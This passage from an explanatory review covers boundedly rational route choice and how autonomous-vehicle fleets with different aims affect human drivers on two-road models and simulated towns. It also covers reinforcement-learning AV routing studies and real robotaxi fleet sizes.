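The bound depends on the tolerance and on n, but not on the size of the network or the amount of traffic. It is also the best possible bound of this kind, as a ring road with five towns shows. One unit of traffic travels from each town to the town three links away clockwise, or two links away counterclockwise. The time on each link equals the total traffic on it in both directions. If everyone goes the short way, each link carries two units and each trip takes 4. If everyone goes the long way, each link carries three units and each trip takes 9. A driver who switched to the short way would then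 need 6. The long way takes 1.5 times as long, so drivers with a tolerance of 50 percent stay on it. Their trips take 9/4 = 2.25 times as long as necessary, which matches the formula's value of 1.5² for n = 1.

On ordinary roads the harm is much smaller. In another of Takalloo and Kwon's examples, two identical roads have travel times proportional to traffic. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the upper bound on the increase in total travel time is 44 percent, but the increase in the worst equilibrium is only 0.8 percent. For roads A and B, with n = 2 and a tolerance of 10 percent, the bound is 33 percent and the increase in the worst equilibrium is 5 percent. Engineers usually use n = 4, which gives a bound of 61 percent for a tolerance of 10 percent and 149 percent for a tolerance of 20 percent.

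Takalloo and Kwon also searched for the worst equilibria on two standard test networks, one with nine junctions and one based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 links. The price of satisficing rose with the tolerance on both networks and was higher in Sioux Falls. It stayed far below the bound, which they call "too large to be practically useful in realistic road networks". The true worst case may be somewhat worse, because their search covered only some of the possible equilibria and could stop at a pattern that was worse than similar ones but not the worst overall.

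To make the search manageable, they replaced tolerant drivers with drivers who always take the route that looks fastest but underestimate the time on some roads. If perceived times are between 80 and 100 percent of the true ones, the chosen route is never more than 25 percent slower than the fastest. Misjudgement can therefore produce the same traffic as a tolerance of 25 percent, so traffic counts alone are not always enough to distinguish the two.

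### Minneapolis after the bridge collapse

The width of real drivers' bands matters for all of these results. Many modellers assumed a value, such as 20 percent of the average travel time, which would be a little over three minutes on roads A and B. Di had field data from the 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis, after which its 140,000 daily users had to take other bridges or cancel their trips. A replacement opened at the same place a year later, but it carried only about 100,000 trips a day. Travel in the region had fallen slightly because of the economic crisis, though not by enough to explain the difference. Traffic on the parallel I-94 bridge, which had temporarily been given an extra lane in each direction, returned to its original level.

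The standard theory does not easily explain this. If travel time on every road rises with traffic, each road has only one possible flow at user equilibrium, so restoring the network should restore the old traffic. If drivers have an indifference band, traffic can settle at a different point, as it did when road A reopened in the example above. Di therefore proposed that commuters would not switch to the new bridge unless it saved them more time than their band.

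To test this, Di used GPS records of 143 commuters. Other researchers had collected the records from two or three weeks before the bridge reopened until eight to ten weeks after. Fewer than 40 percent of the commuters took the fastest route, but 90 percent took a route within five minutes of it, and almost nobody took one more than 20 minutes slower. Commuters who had used the old bridge behaved differently from those who had never used it, and Di estimated separate bands for the two groups.

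The 90 percent figure doesn't establish that the band is five minutes wide, because many commuters may have had no route much more than five minutes slower, in which case even a careless choice would fall within the limit. Some may also have preferred their route for other reasons or not known that the new bridge was faster. Evidence about who switches, and for how large a saving, is more informative. Carrion and Levinson separately analyzed the same records and found that commuters tended to abandon a bridge when its travel time exceeded a threshold, but the threshold depended on the commuter's social background and changed from day to day.

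In surveys that Di cites, the share of people who took the shortest route also varied widely, from 30 percent in Boston to 59 percent in nearby Cambridge and 87 percent in Turin. There is good evidence that many drivers accept slower routes, but a single band for a whole city is a simplification.

### Steering traffic to the best equilibrium

If tolerant drivers will accept many different traffic patterns, someone could try to choose among them. Guo, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Managing mixed traffic with autonomous vehicles*, propose to do this by controlling the routes of a certain number of AVs. Their target is the best boundedly rational equilibrium, the pattern f that solves

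minimise Σ f_r t_r(f), subject to t_r(f) ≤ t_min(f) + ε on every route in use

where f_r is the number of vehicles on route r. Total travel time may be higher than at the system optimum, but no driver has a reason to leave.

The operator can set only the AV routes, and human drivers respond to the resulting travel times, so the operator has to revise its assignment from day to day to reach the target. Guo and colleagues model the human drivers with a general framework rather than a single rule, and prove that it is a "rational behavior adjustment process" with a band. In such a process, traffic shifts on balance from slower routes to faster ones and settles only when every route in use is within the band. AV users accept any assigned route within the same band. Guo and colleagues derive a condition under which traffic converges to the target, and demonstrate the scheme in numerical examples.

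The two roads show why this could work with few AVs. Suppose traffic starts at the user equilibrium, everyone has a two-minute band, and 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are AVs, split between the roads in the same proportion as the other vehicles. The operator moves 47 AVs from A to B, which leaves 708 vehicles on A. Trips then last 15.0 minutes on A and 17.0 on B. The difference is just under two minutes, so no human driver switches, and the average trip falls from 16.4 to 15.6 minutes.

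By contrast, 200 altruistic AVs of the kind that Yi and Wei study achieved nothing on these roads, because perfectly rational drivers filled every gap the AVs left on A. The scheme succeeds because the human drivers on B tolerate a slower trip, not because an operator coordinates the AVs. Yi and Wei show that, if travel times are convex, altruistic AVs that choose separately produce the same equilibrium as a centrally routed fleet with the same aim.

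The number of AVs the operator needs depends on where traffic starts. From the worst equilibrium, with 803 vehicles on A, it would have to move 95 AVs. The operator also has to aim for the best equilibrium, since a fleet operator pursuing its own aims could use the same tolerance among drivers to keep traffic at a worse equilibrium.

### Whether the band is known and stable

On these roads, the best equilibrium lies at the edge of the band, so the scheme is sensitive to errors. If ten more vehicles than planned take B one morning, the difference in travel time between the roads grows by about 0.4 minutes, and human drivers on B begin to leave. Fluctuations of this size are likely among 1,000 drivers. A cautious operator would aim for a split further inside the band and give up part of the gain.

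Misjudging the band has a larger effect. Suppose the operator believes the band is two minutes wide when it is really one. Human drivers then leave B whenever it is more than a minute slower than A, and the operator has to replace them with more AVs. Even with all 200 AVs on B, the operator cannot hold A at 708 vehicles. Traffic settles with about 731 vehicles on A and a mean trip of 16.0 minutes, so the scheme achieves only about half the expected gain. Nearly three quarters of the vehicles on B are AVs.

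Real bands are unlikely to be uniform or fixed. The Minneapolis commuters' thresholds varied between people and between days. Han and colleagues allow for tolerances that depend on a road's quality, its scenery, how well the driver knows it and how heavy traffic is. A tolerance that depends on traffic would complicate an operator's task, because moving AVs changes the traffic and could change the band. Better navigation apps might also narrow the band over time, if some apparent tolerance is really ignorance of faster routes.

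### Whether AV users accept slower routes

Guo and colleagues' other main assumption is that AV users tolerate as much delay as human drivers do. If AV users tolerated none, the operator could not send any AVs to B while A was faster, and the average trip would stay at 16.4 minutes.

The evidence for indifference bands only weakly supports this assumption. Commuters in Minneapolis and in the laboratory were slow to leave a route they already used, but the operator needs people who are willing to be moved from a faster route to a slower one. Someone who keeps to a familiar bridge out of habit might object to being moved. People may also resent a delay someone else chose for them more than one they drifted into, especially if they can see that other travellers are doing better, as in the experiments on fairness between AV passengers and drivers. However, passengers who can read or sleep may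 care less about two extra minutes than drivers do.

AV users will probably also differ from one another. *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021) describes how to find the best routing that keeps each AV user within a personal limit on how much slower their route may be. An operator could send the most flexible users to B, but it would first have to learn their limits, and users would have a reason to understate them.

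*System optimal routing of autonomous vehicles under equilibrium* (Kashmiri, 2024) proposes another option, which is to rotate the slower trips so that travel times even out over a fixed cycle. In the two-road example, 96 of the 200 AVs are on B each day after the operator has moved the 47. If all 200 take turns, each is on B about every other day and its average trip takes 16.0 minutes, down from 16.4 at the user equilibrium. The human drivers on A take 15.0 minutes every day and never take a turn on the slower road.

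## A centrally routed fleet joins human drivers on two roads

The operator in Guo and colleagues' scheme used its AVs to shorten everybody's trips. A company that runs a fleet may have other aims, such as shortening its own passengers' commutes. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens when one operator takes over some of the 1,000 vehicles on roads A and B. The paper is the published version of the study that supplied the two-road example.

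### The simulation

After each trip, human drivers move their estimate for the road they took a fifth of the way towards the latest travel time (a learning rate of 0.2). Someone who expected 14 minutes on A and needed 19 will expect 15 next time, while their estimate for B stays the same. Drivers also have fixed personal tastes, which count as extra or fewer minutes on a road and are drawn at random before the first day from a Gumbel distribution with a spread of 5 minutes. On 90 percent of days, a driver takes the road with the lower total of estimate and taste. On the other 10 percent, the driver picks a road at random, so people who have stopped using a road have some chance of finding out that it has improved.

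The simulation gives the drivers 100 days to settle down and records their travel times for another 100. The researchers then replace a share of the drivers with a fleet of AVs, wait 100 days, and record travel times again on days 301 to 400. Every day, the operator uses its perfect foresight of the human drivers' choices to pick the number of AVs on A that minimises

Φ = λ_AV × (total travel time of the AVs) + λ_H × (total travel time of the human drivers)

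The two weights express the operator's aim.

| Aim | λ_AV | λ_H | What the operator tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Shorten the fleet's own trips |
| Social | 1 | 1 | Shorten everyone's trips |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Shorten the human drivers' trips |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | Lengthen the human drivers' trips |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Lengthen the human drivers' trips at limited cost to the fleet |

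An altruistic fleet might carry goods that do not spoil, so its own delays hardly matter. A malicious operator might hope to push other vehicles out of part of the city and later control that area.

### One hundred selfish AVs

The logit formula approximates settled traffic well in this model, because drivers' tastes follow a Gumbel distribution and their estimates come close to the true travel times. It leaves out the random exploration, which would change the number of vehicles on A by only about six. All the two-road figures below come from this approximation, so they differ slightly from the simulation's results.

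Before the fleet arrives, 670 of the 1,000 drivers take A, and the average trip lasts 15.2 minutes. Selfish AVs then replace 100 of the drivers. A is about three minutes faster than B, but each AV on A also delays the others in the fleet. With about 683 vehicles on A, each additional vehicle lengthens the trip there by 0.027 minutes, which adds a total of 2.7 minutes for 100 AVs. This is less than the three minutes an AV saves by taking A, so the operator sends all 100 to A.

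About 67 of the 100 AVs would have been on A anyway. The other 33 make A more crowded, so some human drivers leave it. With 683 vehicles on A, trips take 14.3 minutes on A and 17.4 minutes on B. At those times, the logit formula puts 64.8 percent of the 900 human drivers, or 583 people, on A. Adding the 100 AVs gives the total of 683.

The AVs' trips now take 14.3 minutes. The human drivers' average rises from 15.2 to 15.4 minutes, because fewer of them use the faster road and that road has become slower. In total, the AV users save about 84 minutes and the human drivers lose about 210. Jamróz and colleagues worry most about this result, in which a small fleet that only tries to shorten its own trips makes other people's trips longer.

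The AV users' gain is measured in minutes of travel time. About a third of them used to take B, and if they chose it because they liked it, they may not welcome a shorter trip on A. The simulation also tracks perceived travel times, which include drivers' tastes, but in the experiments with a fixed AV share it tracks them only for people who keep driving themselves.

### Larger fleets

Once the fleet has more than about 110 vehicles, a selfish operator keeps some of them on B, because they would delay one another too much if they all took A.

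| Selfish AVs | Share of fleet on A | AV mean (minutes) | Human mean (minutes) | Mean for everyone | Standard deviation of travel times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 15.16 | 15.16 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100% | 14.32 | 15.39 | 15.29 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 69% | 15.12 | 15.20 | 15.18 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 59% | 15.25 | 14.75 | 15.00 | 2.1 |
| 700 | 58% | 15.14 | 14.31 | 14.89 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 14.82 | – | 14.82 | 3.3 |

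The human drivers' average travel time returns to its level before the fleet arrived when the AV share reaches about 27 percent, close to the tipping point of around 25 percent in the full simulation. At higher shares, their average is lower than it was before the fleet arrived, and lower than the AVs' average. This happens because the operator leaves space on A to limit delays for its own vehicles there, and the human drivers use some of that space. When all 1,000 vehicles are AVs, the fleet's total travel time is the total for everyone, so a selfish fleet produces the system optimum.

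It is less clear whether a large selfish fleet also gains compared with the drivers it replaced. Jamróz and colleagues conclude in their discussion that it does, with human drivers gaining more, but they report in their results section that the fleet's trips become longer than those of the people it replaced. In the approximation, both can be true at different AV shares. The fleet is slightly worse off when the share is between about 28 and 68 percent, and better off above that. The differences are at most about 0.1 minutes in the middle range, so small changes in the model could reverse them.

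Travel times also become less equal. At the system optimum, trips take 12.1 minutes on A and 18.8 on B. The operator assigns vehicles to the two roads at random each day, so a passenger who travels every day would get some fast trips and some slow ones, whereas a human driver who prefers B makes the slow trip nearly every day.

A social fleet has the opposite effect when it is small. A fleet of 100 AVs all take B, where their trips last 18.0 minutes. The human average falls to 14.6 minutes and the overall average to 15.0. The AV users lose nearly three minutes each and would probably have little reason to stay with this operator. An altruistic fleet sends nearly all its vehicles down whichever road is slower, whatever the AV share. This is very inefficient with a large fleet, because hundreds of AVs crowd onto one road to clear the other for a few human drivers.

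### More accurate drivers and busier roads

Jamróz and colleagues repeated the selfish experiment with spreads from 0.01 minutes, at which people make almost no errors, to 1,000 minutes, at which their choices look random. The same calculation for 100 selfish AVs shows how much the spread matters.

| Human drivers | Mean before the fleet | AV mean | Human mean with the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the faster road | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
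| Spread of 5 minutes | 15.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| Toss a coin | 15.4 | 11.1 | 15.4 |

If everybody takes the faster road, the two travel times are equal and the fleet has nothing to exploit. With up to about 338 selfish AVs, nobody's travel time changes. Larger fleets shorten the average trip for both groups, because the operator puts more vehicles on B than the human drivers did. With 500 AVs, the average falls from 16.4 minutes to 16.2 for the fleet and 15.1 for the human drivers. This agrees with the simulation, in which accurate human drivers gained more than the fleet, particularly at large AV shares. Coin-tossing drivers use A much less than selfish drivers would, and the AVs take advantage of the spare capacity.

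Congestion changes the result in a similar way. The researchers varied the total number of vehicles from 250 to 2,600. In light traffic, the selfish fleet gained considerably and human drivers lost more as the AV share grew. In very heavy traffic, it hardly mattered whether a vehicle was an AV. (For intermediate congestion, their text has AVs doing better than human drivers and a figure caption has them doing worse.)

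The two-road formulas suggest why. With 500 vehicles, A is about seven minutes faster than B, and a fleet of 50 that takes A cuts its average trip from 9.6 to 8.3 minutes. With 2,000 vehicles, the roads differ by only 1.4 minutes on trips of about 31.6 minutes, and each extra vehicle causes much more delay. At that volume, an operator with 200 AVs sends 55 percent of them down A, and 57 percent of human drivers choose it.

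### Operators that want others to be late

A small malicious fleet behaves much like a selfish one, because crowding A is also the best way to delay the people there. A larger one can keep traffic from settling. If 500 malicious AVs all take A, human drivers gradually leave it, and about 252 of the 500 human drivers would remain if the fleet stayed. But once fewer than about 264 are left on A, the operator can do more harm on B, so it moves the whole fleet there. The next day, the trip on A drops from 16.6 to 6.4 minutes and the trip on B rises from 16.3 to 27.7. People then start returning to A, and the fleet follows them.

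At the moment of switching, the average human trip is about 16.5 minutes whichever road the fleet takes, compared with 15.2 before there were any AVs. The AVs' trips are longer too, especially on days when they all take B, which takes 27.7 minutes. In the full simulation, large malicious and disruptive fleets also caused oscillations and longer trips for everyone.

*Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the oscillation. It considers human drivers who minimise their own travel times and a malicious operator who commits to a long-term plan. With two roads, the operator does best by always sending the entire fleet down one road or the other, generally choosing between them at random, because dividing the fleet would do less harm and a predictable fleet would be easier to avoid.

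When Jamróz and colleagues also let people switch between driving and joining the fleet, malicious and disruptive operators ended up with the largest AV shares across a range of settings. A company could therefore have a reason to use these strategies. Drivers considered switching only if they expected to save more than one minute of perceived travel time, and an expected saving of ten minutes gave them a 50 percent chance of switching on a given day. The researchers also discounted time in an AV by various amounts, since passengers do not have to drive. A selfish operator whose AVs offered no extra comfort typically ended up with about 20 percent of the vehicles, a share at which human drivers are worse off than before.

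The later paper *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) examines the commercial motive. It models two identical roads on which a trip takes 1 + q, where q is the fraction of all vehicles on that road. Ninety percent of people like AVs and count a minute in one as 0.7 minutes, while the other 10 percent dislike them and count it as 1.3. If the operator divides traffic evenly every day, each trip takes 1.5, and the people who dislike AVs prefer to drive.

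The operator can get them to join by making driving worse. Each day it chooses a road at random, sends the 90 percent who like AVs down it, and sends the reluctant 10 percent down the other. The crowded road takes 1.9, which the enthusiasts count as 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33. The quiet road takes 1.1, which the reluctant group counts as 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43. Anyone who drives alone has to guess which road will be quiet and can expect a trip of 1.5, so everybody joins the fleet and nobody has a reason to leave. The average trip now takes 1.82 instead of 1.5, an increase of 21 percent.

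This depends on keeping the day's plan from drivers. If a navigation service told them before they left which road the fleet would fill, reluctant passengers could drive themselves on the quiet one. This also depends on people accepting either the uncertainty of driving alone or the fleet's longer trips, rather than travelling at another time or complaining to the city.

### Where the fleet's advantage comes from

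Jamróz and colleagues attribute the AVs' advantage to collective decisions, better information, prediction of human choices, freedom from perception error and instant adaptation. Their main experiment gives the fleet all five at once. The tests with different perception spreads come closest to isolating one of them, but they change the human drivers rather than the AVs.

With 100 selfish AVs, the result is due entirely to the AVs' lack of perception error, or of personal taste. If the 100 vehicles had no common operator and each took the faster road, all of them would still choose A and their trips would still take 14.3 minutes. Prediction also adds almost nothing, because random exploration changes the number of people on A by only six or seven from day to day, while A is faster by three minutes. A private car with accurate data from the day before would therefore do just as well.

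Coordination changes travel times in larger fleets, though it doesn't always help the fleet. When 250 AVs choose independently, they all take A and average 14.9 minutes, while human drivers average 15.8. If the 250 have a common operator, the AV average rises to 15.1 and the human average falls to 15.2. The operator keeps some vehicles off A because, given that day's human choices, this shortens the fleet's total travel time. But over the following weeks more human drivers move to A, and the fleet loses more time than it saved. An operator that planned further ahead could commit to sending the whole fleet down A every day. With 500 AVs, coordination helps the fleet, cutting the AV average from 16.3 to 15.2 minutes and the human average from 16.4 to 14.8.

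Fast adaptation has little value once traffic has settled, but the malicious fleet relies on it. That fleet also needs to know where people are about to go, which is harder in practice than in the simulation. In settled traffic, the simulated drivers change roads on roughly one day in ten, mostly because of exploration. The Bonn students changed roads in about a quarter of rounds, and some of them did so after good trips. The researchers argue that real cities would offer AVs even more opportunities because networks are more complicated and people less consistent. Those features would also make traffic harder to predict, and the researchers acknowledge that real operators would probably have to learn from experience. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* that AVs that learn routes by trial often fail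 to find the best ones, even in trivial cases.

An older study of taxis also suggests that better reasoning can benefit drivers without a common operator. Ahmed, Varakantham and Cheng (2012), in *Uncertain Congestion Games with Assorted Human Agent Populations*, modelled about 8,000 taxis in Singapore whose drivers choose which of 79 zones to search for customers. They used a cognitive hierarchy, in which a level-0 driver ignores what the others will do, a level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, and each higher level responds to a mixture of the levels below it. They estimated from GPS records of taxis during the morning peak that real drivers reasoned at an average level between 1.2 and 1.6.

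They then simulated mixtures of these drivers and perfectly rational ones, who made up 20 to 80 percent of the total. The rational drivers earned more than the others at every share, and they earned more when there were fewer of them. This resembles the advantage of a small selfish fleet, although each taxi driver acts alone and chooses a zone, not a route. The simulation probably overstates what such advice would be worth in practice, because the rational drivers predicted the others' behaviour with the same model that generated it.

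### When AVs count everyone's delay

The altruistic AVs that Yi and Wei study have what Jamróz and colleagues call a social aim: they count everyone's travel time, including their own. The human drivers are selfish and make no errors. Traffic is in equilibrium if two conditions hold for every route r:

- Where people drive, t_r is as low as on any other route.
- Where AVs drive, t_r + m_r is as low as on any other route.

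Here m_r is the marginal cost of a vehicle on route r, summed over the roads along it. Yi and Wei prove that, for the usual travel-time formulas, only one total amount of traffic on each road satisfies both conditions. The number of AVs on each road may still be undetermined. If two roads are identical, for instance, any division of AVs and human drivers between them satisfies both conditions as long as each road carries half the traffic.

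Each altruistic AV beyond the first 245 frees space on road A that no other car takes, and the average trip falls from 16.4 minutes to the optimal 14.8 as the number of AVs rises to about 403. With a perception spread of 5 minutes, even 100 such AVs shorten the average trip, since many human drivers on road B do not move to A when it becomes a little faster. Models that assume human drivers always choose the faster road may therefore underestimate how much a small altruistic fleet could shorten trips.

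More generally, Yi and Wei show that altruistic AVs cannot increase total travel time if no route ends up with more human drivers than before. The AVs then only replace people who used to drive on each route, without pushing others onto worse routes. This condition can always be met when the alternatives are parallel roads, or several sets of parallel roads in series.

Altruistic AVs have no effect in any network where all routes take equally long when empty and the travel time on every road is b + k f^n, where f is the traffic on that road and n is the same everywhere. Each vehicle on a road then adds n k f^n to the other vehicles' total travel time, which is n times its own congestion delay. Since the empty-route times are equal, the route with the least congestion delay is best for both selfish and altruistic vehicles.

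On some networks, altruistic AVs increase total travel time. Yi and Wei give an example with a small web of connected roads and a direct road from start to finish, which takes 18.3 minutes when empty (assuming times are in minutes). All the traffic initially uses the web, where every trip takes 13.9 minutes. Altruistic AVs switch to the direct road because, if the other vehicles kept to their routes, the reduction in congestion would outweigh the AVs' own longer trips. But human drivers then change routes within the web, which cancels part of the benefit. According to the formulas, each of the first AVs to switch adds 4.41 minutes to its own trip and saves the human drivers only 4.38 minutes in total.

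Total travel time in this example rises until the AV share reaches about 5 percent. The increase is less than 0.1 percent, too small to notice, though it could be larger in other networks. Yi and Wei give a condition for checking a particular network with linear travel times: total travel time rises at small AV shares if the AVs lose more time on their new route than human drivers save after adjusting their own routes.

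The match between separate altruistic AVs and a centrally routed fleet depends on convex travel times, meaning that each extra vehicle adds at least as much delay as the one before. If the human drivers' choices are fixed and the separate AVs are in equilibrium, rerouting any one AV would not reduce total travel time. When travel times are convex, if no small change to the AVs' routes reduces the total, no larger change does either. The equilibrium therefore has the lowest total travel time the AVs can achieve, and a central operator would choose it too.

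This does not hold for selfish AVs. A selfish AV routing itself ignores all the delay it causes, while a selfish operator counts the part that falls on its own fleet, so 500 selfish AVs behave differently with and without an operator. The result for altruistic AVs assumes that the operator and the human drivers choose at the same time. An operator that moved first and planned for people's reactions might do better, as in Guo and colleagues' scheme.

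### How large real fleets are

Today's AV fleets are far smaller than those in the simulations. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Its largest local fleet, in the San Francisco area, had just over 1,200 vehicles, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). For those 1,200 to make up 10 percent of traffic, the whole area could have only 10,800 other vehicles on its roads. Even a fleet five times as large would reach that share only if total traffic were no more than 60,000 vehicles.

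A fleet could make up a larger share of traffic on one busy bridge or airport road than in the city as a whole, and the two-road model resembles such a bottleneck more than it does a city. Jamróz and colleagues also point out that their fleet could represent people who subscribe to a common route-guidance service but still drive themselves. Such a service could reach a large share of traffic much sooner than robotaxis, but its users could ignore any route they didn't like.

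An operator could send empty robotaxis by the slower road without delaying anyone inside, although some cars would reach their next customer later. A social or altruistic aim would therefore be less of a burden for the operator than the simulations suggest. In California, Waymo drove 47.9 percent of its miles in the third quarter of 2026 without a rider, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

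## Autonomous vehicles that learn their routes in simulated towns

The fleet operator on roads A and B knew in advance exactly what human drivers would do each morning. A real operator would have to learn this from experience, as would a private AV that chooses its own route. A group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, including several of the researchers behind the two-road simulation, has studied how well AVs can learn by trial and error, mostly on street networks copied from real towns. The group uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains many software agents together, each adjusting its behaviour to the rewards it receives.

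### One trip a day

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number it learns to maximize. In the Kraków studies, each vehicle is an agent and makes one trip a day. Before it leaves, an AV observes something about the vehicles that set out earlier, such as how many took each route. Its action is to pick one of two to four routes, and it cannot switch routes until the next day. If the AV is selfish, its reward is minus its own travel time, so a trip of 300 seconds gives a reward of −300. The learning algorithm then adjusts the AV's policy, the rule that turns observations into route choices.

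Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps an estimate of the reward for each route. It usually takes the route with the best estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. When there is only one decision a day, it updates its estimates in basically the same way as the human drivers in the two-road simulation, who move their estimate part of the way towards the latest travel time. Other algorithms, such as REINFORCE, directly adjust the probability of choosing each route, raising it if good rewards followed that choice. A learning AV is therefore fairly similar to a simulated human driver. Its main advantages are that it has some information about the same day's traffic and that it stops experimenting once training ends.

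The travel times come from SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source program that simulates each car separately. Cars speed up when the road is clear, keep their distance from the car in front and give way at junctions, so queues form much as they do on real streets. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that connects SUMO to standard learning algorithms. An experiment starts with only human drivers, who settle into habits over 100 days or more. Some of them then switch to AVs, which keep their owners' origins, destinations and departure times and start to learn. The AVs then stop learning, and the researchers record travel times for a test period. As in the two-road simulation, the AVs drive exactly as people do.

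A single AV among drivers with fixed habits can learn its routes easily, because each route has a typical travel time that the AV can estimate from enough trips. When several AVs learn at once, the travel times depend on which routes the others try that day. An AV may test a good route on a morning when five others are testing it too, and conclude that the route is slow. By the time it has corrected this mistake, the others have changed their policies and the correction is out of date. Computer scientists call such an environment non-stationary. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that agents trained only against one another can also settle on equilibria that human drivers would never reach.

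A single agent that chooses routes for all the AVs could avoid the problem, but it would have to choose among 1,024 combinations for ten AVs with two routes each, and 4^1,000 for 1,000 vehicles with four routes each.

### Ten learners at a give-way sign

Psarou and colleagues tested how much this matters on a network with 22 commuters and two routes. Route 0 is slightly shorter, but its drivers must give way to those on route 1 where the routes meet. If all 22 commuters take route 0, nobody has to wait. If they all take route 1, nobody gains by switching, because a driver on route 0 would have to wait for the stream of cars on route 1. Both patterns are equilibria, but everyone's trip is shorter when they all take route 0.

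Rosenthal's potential function argument does not apply to this junction, because it assumes the travel time on a road depends only on the traffic on that road. Here, cars on route 1 delay cars on route 0. In a later test on the same network, removing one AV from route 1 would have saved an AV on route 0 about 21 seconds, and removing another would have saved it 9.6 seconds. So while some AVs are still trying route 1, route 0 looks worse to the others than it would once every car used it.

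The human drivers first learned for 200 days. When one AV then replaced one of them, every algorithm quickly found the best route. When ten AVs learned at the same time, only IPPO and MAPPO found it within 8,000 days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. Both algorithms limit how much a policy can change in one update, which probably helps when everyone else is changing too. Some of the other algorithms failed with just four AVs. Letting human drivers adapt as well made the results worse, because traffic could shift from the better equilibrium to the worse one if they sometimes tried the other route. Training the AVs centrally helped in some cases, but a central system would need to know where passengers are going.

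This result reflects the algorithms more than AVs in general. A navigation program that looked up the faster route would have kept all 22 vehicles on route 0 from the start. Psarou and colleagues argue that real cities would be harder for learning algorithms, because demand changes from day to day, accidents happen, and the number of feasible routes can reach 10⁴⁰.

Results on realistic networks have also been discouraging. *URB* (the Urban Routing Benchmark; Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test on 29 real road networks. In the main comparison, 40 percent of the drivers become AVs and train for 6,000 days. The benchmark compares four standard algorithms with three baselines: the human drivers' own way of choosing, a rule that sends each vehicle down its shortest route regardless of congestion, and random choice. After training, the algorithms still rarely outperformed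 the human drivers.

The model of human drivers in *URB* allows for thresholds below which a driver ignores a difference in travel time, much like an indifference band. *URB* sets these thresholds to zero because many other settings made the traffic unstable. Its simulated drivers are therefore less boundedly rational than the model allows, and the benchmark does not show how learning AVs would do among drivers who settle for a good-enough route.

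### Six aims in a Hungarian town

An AV can be rewarded for something other than reducing its own travel time. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) gave AVs six different aims on the streets of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. They simulated 1,200 drivers travelling from two origins to two destinations, with three routes for each origin-destination pair. After 1,000 days, 377 of the drivers became AVs, each learning separately by a form of Q-learning. The human drivers' habits stayed fixed for the next 3,000 days while the AVs trained. For the last 2,000 days, human drivers and AVs learned at the same time.

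The table compares travel times at the end with those before the AVs arrived. Positive numbers mean shorter trips.

| Aim | What each AV tries to do | AVs | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Shorten its own trip | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Collaborative | Shorten its own trip and other AVs' trips | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Competitive | Shorten its own trip and lengthen human drivers' trips | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
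| Social | Shorten its own trip and everyone's average trip | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Altruistic | Shorten everyone's average trip | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
| Malicious | Lengthen human drivers' trips | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The first four aims produced almost the same traffic. In each case, the AVs crowded onto the best routes and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Competitive AVs did only slightly more harm than collaborative ones, and social AVs only slightly less.

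The altruistic AVs were meant to shorten the average trip, but they lengthened it by 7 percent. Each AV's reward was the average travel time of the vehicles that left within about five minutes of it. Suppose there are 200 such vehicles, and one AV's route choice adds a total of 60 seconds to the others' trips. The average then changes by 0.3 seconds, while the choices of other AVs, which are also experimenting, may change it by much more. The reward is therefore a poor guide to whether the AV's own choice was good or bad. This also explains why the social AVs behaved like selfish ones. Half of their reward depended on their own travel time, which responds clearly to the route they take, and the other half was mostly noise.

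The malicious AVs did find a way to cause harm, but they also greatly harmed themselves. They took the longest route between one pair of places more often than other AVs did, apparently because traffic on it had priority at junctions, which made human drivers wait. They became more effective after the human drivers resumed learning. Unlike the malicious operator in the two-road simulation, these AVs could neither coordinate with each other nor anticipate human choices.

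### A reward for sparing others delay

An AV that cares about others needs a signal that isolates its own effect on them. The Kraków group obtains one by running each simulated day again without that AV. The reward of AV i is

r_i = −e_i − β m_i

where e_i is its own travel time and β is the weight it gives to other people's delay. The marginal cost m_i is a sum over all other vehicles:

m_i = Σ (travel time of j with i on the road − travel time of j without i)

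All the other vehicles keep their routes and departure times in the second run, which researchers call a counterfactual simulation.

Suppose an AV's usual route takes it 400 seconds and adds 50 seconds to the other vehicles' trips in total. If the AV gives the others' time a weight of 0.1, its reward is −400 − 0.1 × 50 = −405. Another route takes 403 seconds but adds only 10 seconds to the others' trips, for a reward of −404, so the AV will learn to take it. At this weight, the AV accepts one extra second for every ten seconds it saves other people. A selfish AV has a weight of zero, while an AV with a weight of 1 counts everyone's time equally, like the altruistic AVs that Yi and Wei study.

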